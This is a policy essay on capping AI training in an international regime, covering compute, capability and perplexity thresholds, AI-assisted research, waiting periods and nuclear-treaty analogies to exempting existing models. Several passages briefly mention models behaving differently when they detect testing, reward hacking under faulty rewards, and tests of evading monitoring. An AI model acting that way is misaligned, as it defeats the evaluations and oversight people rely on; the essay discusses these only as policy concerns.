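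An exempt model can produce training material for other models. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 worked answers, mostly from a version of R1, and trained smaller existing models on them. One of these, a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen series, solved 72.6% of the AIME problems at the first attempt. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcement learning, the model solved 47%.

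Far less material can be enough. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a related Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Its AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they also made it reason for longer. The test has 30 questions, so the last gain was two more correct answers. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and used at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is 1/400 of the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval, and the cluster was just small enough to stay outside the draft's monitored sites.

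But the student model has to be good already. Alibaba trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the MIRI draft would now allow. A new student trained under the cap would start from a lower level. Teaching therefore spreads the abilities of exempt models to more people and cheaper hardware, but probably does less to raise the highest level any model reaches. B could even benefit by training its models on answers from A's exempt model, unless A found a way to stop it.

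### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run of C FLOP after t years can produce a model as capable as one that needed C × gᵗ FLOP at the start. Efficiency then improves tenfold in log 10 ÷ log g years.

Scher and colleagues take their rate of algorithmic progress, threefold a year (g = 3), from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). At that rate, after about 2.1 years, training with 10²³ FLOP achieves what took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimates about sixfold a year, which shortens that time to about 1.3 years.

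The two estimates measure somewhat different things. The older one is based on more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 and compares how well the models predicted text. The computation needed for a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months, which means a tenfold gain takes between 1.4 and 3.9 years. The newer estimate combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Those benchmarks test finished models, so the sixfold figure includes some of the benefit of post-training and better data, which may be part of the reason it is higher.

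Neither rate measures post-training separately, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low. Large-scale reinforcement learning is new, so progress could be faster than sixfold if its users are still finding easy efficiency gains. Progress could also stall if pre-training does limit what post-training can achieve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the efficiency gained since 2012 came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones, which would make the historical rates too high under a low cap.

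A ban on algorithm research would lower g, but probably not to 1, the value at which methods stop improving. Developers would still have methods they had discovered but not yet used, and some research would continue in secret. Research by AI models could raise g. The table shows how long a tenfold gain takes at different paces of research. At half the pace, a year's work produces what six months' work did before.

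| Pace of research on methods | Tenfold gain, if the normal rate is threefold a year | Tenfold gain, if the normal rate is sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of normal | 21 years | 13 years |
| Half of normal | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Normal | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Twice normal | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |

A research ban that was 90% effective would thus make the cap last for more than a decade. But the calculation assumes steady progress, and a single idea sometimes brings years' worth of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. They worry most about a comparable discovery in inference or fine-tuning, because inspectors might get little warning of it.

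### Whether existing models speed up AI research

The bottom row of the table would apply if exempt models could do enough AI research to double the pace of the field. The MIRI draft allows inference on existing models partly on the premise that the models of August 2025 were too weak to do this. Scher and colleagues accept that a model able to automate much of AI development would require controls on inference as well as training, and that such controls would be more invasive.

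The premise was reasonable at the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them. In August 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's newly released GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes.

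Models improved a great deal over the following year. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours on the same measure, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. To test judgement, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's choice was at least as good 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

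Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it would be inflated if Claude tends to overrate its own part in the work.

OpenAI reported on 18 November that its agents had finished an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference systems.

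These percentages describe the tasks that staff chose to hand over, and OpenAI warned, according to Infobae, that a change in those choices may explain part of the rise. They also don't measure how much faster research went. An agent that watches a training run overnight spares someone from having to stay up, but it may not speed up the next discovery. Researchers still attributed most of the central ideas behind OpenAI's latest models to people, although some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with an agent.

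*My picture of the present in AI* explains why saving a lot of labour can speed up progress only a little. It estimates that AI made engineering at a leading developer 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, and research also needs computation for experiments. The better algorithms that research produces account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and more computation and data account for the rest. The estimate predates the autumn's models, but the reasoning still applies. In August, the month of the 26% figure, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

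The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on training, computation and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews, according to extracts in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

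The figure is best treated as provisional, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI does best, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of a similar index since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates from late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is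 only 17% faster, though the two periods overlap.

Staff surveys give much higher numbers and deserve less weight. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, citing small samples, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even a fourfold gain very unlikely, if that means the same benefit as every employee working four times as fast at everything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that an eightfold rise in lines of code per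 engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

None of this refutes the premise about the models of August 2025. Six months after that date, Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research, even with newer models. But a regime agreed now would exempt the models of late 2026, for which the premise looks false. METR's result depends partly on three models that Anthropic had not released, which finished training between July and October. If the cut-off applies to weights, those models would also be exempt.

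It is harder to estimate how much research an exempt model could do under a regime. Anthropic's pace of progress doubled while the company was free to run large experiments and could replace the models doing its research with better ones every month or two. Under a halt, the models would stay roughly the same and a cap would limit the experiments. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this, and it was studying a company without such limits. A doubled pace therefore seems too high an estimate for a frozen model under a strict cap. It may not be too high if the cap applies only to large training runs, because many ideas can be tested on small models first.

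### The waiting period for new models

Anthropic has adopted a rule that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on future models, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gupta reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

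He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps to build a better model, which then helps to build the next one sooner. With a 14-day wait, there could be at most 26 rounds a year in which each model builds its successor, compared with six for a 60-day wait and four for a 90-day wait. Anthropic's recent internal models finished training a month or two apart. At that pace, a 14-day wait would take up between a quarter and half of the time that a model is the newest. A 90-day wait would keep each model out of this research until after its successor was trained. Older models could keep working in the meantime, so research would slow down but not stop.

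The rule would leave a gap in a regime that exempts existing models, because A's model would finish its wait within three months of the end of its training and could then do AI research indefinitely. To prevent that, the regime would need a lasting restriction on use. Drafters would also have to decide whether post-training restarts the wait. Restarting it would give developers a reason to save up improvements for a few large updates, but otherwise they could turn an old model into what is effectively a new one without waiting.

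Critics who want stricter rules consider the waits far too short. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to the wider approach of judging models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced AI development until federal rules exist.

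Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the plan but doubts that Anthropic will support it in Congress. He wrote that the only federal bill the company had backed was not meant to do what Amodei's essay describes. That is a fair reason to doubt the company, but it is little evidence about whether a wait would work.

Fist and colleagues prefer a different form of pacing. They would define thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to create severe risks. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Unlike a waiting period, this could apply to an old model as easily as to a new one. But someone would have to measure the risk well enough to set the thresholds, and METR needed 11 weeks of privileged access to estimate the speed of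 research at one company.

A developer that waits also loses time to one that doesn't. In June, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware. A 14-day wait is apparently short enough for the company to accept even if its rivals don't, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it over time. American developers would lose more time under a legal wait of 90 days in the United States, and would have good reason to ask whether Chinese developers were waiting too.

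The rule also depends on the purpose of the work, which the company decides. A new model may repair security faults during the 14 days but not design a better training method. Many tasks fall between these two. For example, making a data centre's software run faster for customers might also make the next training run cheaper.

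## Leaving existing models and facilities outside the regime

The simplest concession to A is to leave its models and data centres out of the regime. A system can fall outside because the rule's measure misses it, because the text exempts a whole class of systems, or because the text covers only what developers do after the cut-off date. Governments negotiate class exemptions deliberately, but a poorly chosen measure can leave out a leading model by accident.

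### Lines based on training computation

Most current laws on frontier models set thresholds by training computation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

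The table applies these lines to some well-known models. Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, and Grok 4 is a 2025 model from xAI. The Grok 4 figure is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | 10²⁴ (MIRI draft) | 10²⁵ (EU) | 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | over | under | under |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | over | over | under |
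| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | over | over | under |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | less than 10²⁶ | probably over | not public | under |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | over | over | over |

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. So most of Anthropic's recent models are not frontier models under a law that the company endorsed. Anthropic still has company-wide duties if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above that threshold.

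Four days before Kaplan's essay, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as a burden on smaller developers. He put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Both men could be right, if other companies trained their models with much more compute than Anthropic did. But the figures are so far apart that drafters can't know which existing models a threshold would cover until developers disclose how much compute they used.

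A compute threshold can also cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A threshold between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5.

An existing model may cross the compute threshold later, because California's count includes fine-tuning and other modifications, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and each round of post-training adds 5% of that, about the share DeepSeek spent on R1. The third round would take the total past 10²⁶. The European Commission can also catch a model that its own threshold misses, by designating it as a systemic risk. An international regime could copy that power, but only if A and B trusted the same body to use it.

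### Lines based on ability, money or facility size

A capability test examines what a finished model can do, so it works on old models as well as new ones. Many developers already name dangerous abilities in advance and test for them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without access to the model. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

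A more general limit could be based on an index that combines benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Anthropic has an internal version, and Kaplan's essay gives several older models' scores on that version. A limit of 140 would have covered OpenAI's o3 (149) and o1 (142.5) and, barely, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (140), but not GPT-4.5 (137) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130).

Test results arrive only after the developer has trained the model. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and better tools can make an unchanged model capable enough to fail a test it passed a year earlier. The regime would therefore have to repeat its tests, but the owner of an excluded model would have no duty to allow that.

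Some drafts set the threshold by revenue or spending instead. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, says that the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced in the US Congress, reserves its full licensing scheme for companies with very large revenues and AI spending. SB 53 likewise places extra duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A financial threshold covers rich incumbents however efficiently they train, but it would miss a government laboratory, because it has no sales revenue.

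A facility threshold is based on computing capacity, regardless of the models involved. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. The MIRI draft's threshold of 16 chips is about 6,000 times lower.

An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, so a threshold as high as the one in Biden's order would cover the sites that could do the very largest runs. But a cluster just below that threshold, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The order also counted only chips in a single data centre, so an owner could have avoided the threshold by splitting a larger cluster between two buildings. A low threshold would make both problems much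 smaller, but it would also cover a great many existing sites that could never train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. The model processes a passage that was not in its training data and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the passage has four tokens, and the model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the ones that actually came next. The product of these is 0.01, and its fourth root, about 0.316, is their geometric mean. Perplexity is one divided by that, or about 3.16, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely tokens. Developers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.15 here, and call it log-perplexity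 or loss.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of several OpenAI models on a sample of the company's code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which would be a probability of about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

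He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. The agreement would name the advance they need, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supports the idea and adds that the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on monitoring. Neither essay gives a number for that limit.

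A limit of 0.70 would permit all of OpenAI's existing models, in effect leaving them outside the regime. B might object less to this than to a low compute cap that stopped it from matching A, because a limit slightly beyond A's best model stops A first and lets B catch up. The drawback is that both keep building more capable models until they reach the limit.

That might not take long. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss on OpenAI's sample fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but grants that it is possible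 because the sample is small.

Comparing rival developers is harder than following one of them, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The total loss is 200 for both, so they predict the passage equally well, but a limit of 0.9 per token would stop only the first. Dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens solves this. Microsoft has published a comparable figure for its MAI-2 Base model, 0.819, but Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test sample. A Chinese developer would probably have neither, and might reasonably object to a limit based on how well its model predicts an American company's code.

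Some older evidence suggests that loss is a good guide to ability. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that models of different sizes performed equally well on a range of tasks if they had the same pre-training loss. But the models all shared the same training data, tokeniser and network design, and a regime could not hold these constant across competing companies.

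Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. His essay compares capability and pre-training loss for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 is the stronger model by 12 points. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140. thezvi makes a similar point from OpenAI's data, where GPT-5.2 had barely better loss than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. This weakness matters a great deal for exclusion, because the owner of an exempt model could improve it as much as o3 improved on GPT-4o without coming any closer to the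 limit.

Kaplan also expects developers to find ways to game the number once a limit depended on it. If only pre-training had a limit, developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, where a faulty reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. He points out that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fall as its pre-trained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as he partly admits, because the models have also become more aware of being tested.

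He would rather combine capability indexes with auditors inside the companies, a delay before a new model helps to build its successor, and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because OpenAI had already listed advances outside pre-training among the problems with perplexity and wants other evaluations alongside it. Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Near that minimum, a small drop in loss would mean a large gain in ability, so successive limits would have to be closer and closer together.

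### Exemptions for military, national and commercial systems

A system that the text explicitly exempts would not be covered, even with a perfect measure. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty that sets no limits on training, excludes national defence and allows its parties to exempt activities that protect national security.

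Governments often insist on exemptions, but getting one doesn't commit them to joining. In 1997, negotiators at Kyoto left emissions from multilateral military operations out of national climate targets, as the Pentagon wanted, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

The word "exclusively" in the European text keeps a system that serves both an army and ordinary customers at least partly under the law. Without it, a developer might take its whole business outside a regime by signing a defence contract. This risk is larger for AI than for most military equipment, because the army's copy of a model can have the same weights as the commercial one and run on the same kind of chip.

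Nuclear inspection rules include a narrower military exemption. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a government can withdraw material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. It must first make an arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it must keep the agency informed of the total quantity withdrawn. Inspection resumes when the material returns to peaceful use. An AI regime could similarly require a government to declare how many chips it was withdrawing, but not what they were for.

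A commercial exemption would cover models already on sale, so that customers could keep services they depend on. Since companies own nearly all the leading models, this could easily be the largest exemption. It would also favour developers that released their models quickly over those that delayed release for more safety testing.

### Rules that cover only future activity

SB 53 covers developers but leaves their older models mostly alone. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. A model already on sale when the law took effect needed no such report until its developer substantially modified it. Developers must report serious incidents whether or not they release a new model.

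California may reduce this gap. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations in November for independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The recommendations would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The shutdown power and a cap on use could both apply to a model finished years earlier.

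### How India chose which reactors to exempt

The US–India nuclear agreement shows what can happen when a government picks its own exemptions. India never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose cut-off date kept it out of the group of recognised nuclear-weapon states. After India's first nuclear test, in 1974, the main exporting countries gradually stopped selling it reactors and fuel.

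In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed that India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA inspection. In return, the United States would work to reopen nuclear trade with India.

In its separation plan of March 2006, India promised to have 14 of its 22 power reactors, running or under construction, under inspection by 2014. Six of the 14 were already under inspection, or soon would be, because foreign suppliers had required it, so the plan added eight. The other eight power reactors stayed outside, as did two fast breeder reactors, a type that can produce more plutonium than it uses. India also excluded any facility inside a larger site of strategic importance, even if the facility itself normally did no military work, and kept the sole right to decide whether a future reactor was civilian.

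Other governments then had to agree. The IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement in August 2008, the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted their restrictions in September, and the US Congress gave its final approval in October. The process had taken more than three years. As India had promised, inspectors had access to all 14 reactors by the end of 2014.

Critics of the deal worried that because India had too little uranium of its own, importing fuel for the inspected reactors would leave more domestic uranium for weapons. In December 2005, the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam had recommended putting as many reactors as possible on the civilian list for this reason. Alexander Glaser and M. V. Ramana estimated in 2007 that the larger breeder reactor could make about 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 28 weapons at five kilograms each. That figure was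 a theoretical capacity, and the reactor's construction fell many years behind schedule.

Computing power is interchangeable in much the same way. Suppose A has an exempt data centre and an inspected one, and the regime gives it access to other members' chips as a reward for joining. A can serve all its customers from the inspected and shared chips, then use the whole exempt site for training. An exemption for half of A's capacity could therefore shield most of its training from the regime.

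Pakistan asked for a deal like India's, and the United States refused. China went on to build more reactors in Pakistan, saying that an earlier agreement between the two countries covered them.

### The dispute over existing fissile material

India's deal also affected a treaty that diplomats had been trying to negotiate since the 1990s, which would ban the production of fissile material for weapons. Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a nuclear weapon. The UN General Assembly called for the treaty in December 1993, but left unclear whether it should also cover material that states already had.

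Gerald Shannon, a Canadian ambassador, found a compromise in March 1995 by proposing a mandate for talks on a production ban, with a note that any delegation could raise existing stocks once the talks began. The talks were to be held at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 members and works by consensus. A committee met briefly in 1998 and then lapsed. In the following years, other disputes were at least as much of an obstacle as the question of stocks. China, for example, wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, and the Bush administration doubted that anyone could verify a ban.

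In May 2009, the Conference finally adopted a programme that included the negotiations. Pakistan went along with it at first, but then blocked the decisions needed to start work and kept blocking the talks in later years. Thirty years after the General Assembly's resolution, negotiations had still not begun.

Pakistan argues that a ban on future production alone would make India's advantage permanent. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that Pakistan has about half a tonne of plutonium for weapons and India about 0.7 tonnes. India also has several tonnes of uninspected plutonium from power reactors, which Pakistan fears it could use in weapons. Pakistan believes India's deal with the United States increased this threat by freeing India's own uranium for weapons. Pakistan therefore wants a treaty that covers existing stocks and reduces the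 differences between them. It also complains that the larger nuclear powers support a ban that would not constrain them, because they have already made all the material they need.

The United States, Britain, France and India are among the states that want to ban only future production of fissile material for weapons. They consider a cap the necessary first step, because stocks can keep growing without a treaty. Past production is also much harder to verify, because inspectors would have to reconstruct decades of records, and a state's stock figures reveal roughly how many weapons it could build. Supporters of the narrower ban add that Shannon's compromise already allows Pakistan to bring up existing stocks in the negotiations. Pakistan came to reject the compromise's ambiguity, because a right to discuss stocks doesn't oblige anyone to reduce them.

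Both positions are partly self-serving. Pakistan expanded its plutonium production from one reactor to four during the deadlock, so it benefited from the delay. But its complaint is the same as B's. A limit on new production favours whoever has already produced the most, and a state that the agreement needs can refuse to accept such a limit.

### When exclusion is worth its price

Supporters of exclusion can argue that a narrow treaty now is better than a complete one in five years. Developers will release new models and finish new data centres while negotiators argue over the old ones. A rule on future training runs requires no inventory of existing chips or decision about which models to withdraw. But the fissile material talks show that exclusion saves time only if the parties it leaves behind can tolerate it. Even India's deal took three years, although India had written its own list.

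Secrecy is a more practical reason. Armed forces won't readily show their AI systems to a rival's inspectors, and a developer may fear that inspection would help someone steal its weights. If the exempt item is a stored model, inspectors can leave it alone and still monitor the places where anyone could retrain it. Exempting a data centre is far more dangerous because models can be trained there. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest that the MIRI draft allows, in about seven hours. In a year, they could complete more than 1,200 such runs, or a dozen of 10²⁶ FLOP. Exempting a large facility therefore makes sense only if members have another way to detect training there, or trust its owner enough that they hardly need to inspect it.

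The leader may also refuse to join unless the regime excludes existing models and facilities. In the worked example, the leader joined once the regime exempted 40% of existing systems. In practice, this works only if the leader knows what would satisfy it. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. If the American government thinks this way, exempting today's models will not be enough, because the government would want a larger lead than the one the exemption protects.

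How long the exemption keeps A ahead depends on the limit the regime sets for everyone else. If B can train up to A's present level, B catches up in roughly the time it would have needed anyway, unless A can keep improving its exempt model through post-training. Unlike plutonium, which keeps its value for thousands of years, an AI model normally goes out of date as competitors make better ones. A strict cap slows those competitors, so an exempt model keeps its value longer under the regimes meant to be safest.

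If one government gets an exemption, others will want one too. If the United States exempts data centres that it calls military, China can do the same, and neither will know how much computing power the other has exempted. The two might accept this, since each has less to fear from the other's exempt systems if it has some of its own. But the safety benefit shrinks for both, and countries with no exemption have another reason to stay outside the regime.

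A closed list of named sites, each with a fixed computing capacity, would limit these demands better than a category that each government defines for itself. India's list was closed only for the reactors it already had or was building. A list of data centres that didn't cap their capacity would be looser still, because an owner could replace all the chips in an exempt building with faster ones every few years.

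## Grandfathering: admitting existing models on special terms

Grandfathering lets A keep its model but attaches duties to it. A loses some of the freedom that exclusion would give it, and B gets some protection against what the model might become. How much each gains depends on the clause, which needs a cut-off date, a register of what existed on that date, a list of permitted uses, a limit on changes, and a decision about when, if ever, the special terms end.

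### The MIRI draft's terms for old models

Scher and colleagues set the cut-off at the date their agreement enters into force. They treat any AI "created" before then as an old model, but don't say when a model counts as created. This matters for unfinished runs, because developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training. Suppose a developer is 60% of the way through a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the cut-off date. It has to stop the run, but it could reasonably argue that its latest saved copy, trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is an old model that it may keep.

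The draft's register lists chip clusters, with their location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It doesn't list models, although there would have been few to include. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 above 10²⁵. Without such a list, an owner could train a model in secret and pass it off as an old one. A published model has a public release date, but the date on a private file proves little, so owners would have to submit a digital fingerprint of their weights on the cut-off date.

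Owners may keep running old models, including existing versions of ChatGPT, for almost any purpose except the AI research that the draft restricts. The owner of a monitored cluster must switch it off if inspectors can't establish what it is doing. Scher and colleagues list permission to keep using AI chips as one of the reasons to join.

The limits on change depend on the size of each training run.

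| Size of the run (FLOP) | Training a new model | Further training of an old model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | free | free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | needs approval | needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | needs approval | forbidden |
| Above 10²⁴ | forbidden | forbidden |

So the draft is stricter about continuing to train an old model than about training a new one. It lets the owner keep a model that nobody could legally train today. That doesn't help the owner of a small old model, who would often do better to train a new one.

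When a training run needs approval, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing at the site, and either can refuse or demand changes. The developer must also give the agreement's technical staff access to its code and data, and use only techniques from an approved list. Each government could therefore block any sizeable update to the other country's models, and a French developer would need permission from both.

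*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds as the MIRI draft but a looser approval rule. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead, though the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. A council of 15 states supervises the agency and decides most questions by majority. This would give B less control over A's updates than the MIRI draft does, and other countries more.

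The MIRI draft sets no end date for the special terms. The head of its technical body can lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. So the terms for old models would become stricter for more than 30 days only if the two governments that benefit most from them agreed.

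### A model that nobody can recall

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B shows how the rules would work for an open-weight model. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the draft's limit for a new model. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell them. The model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

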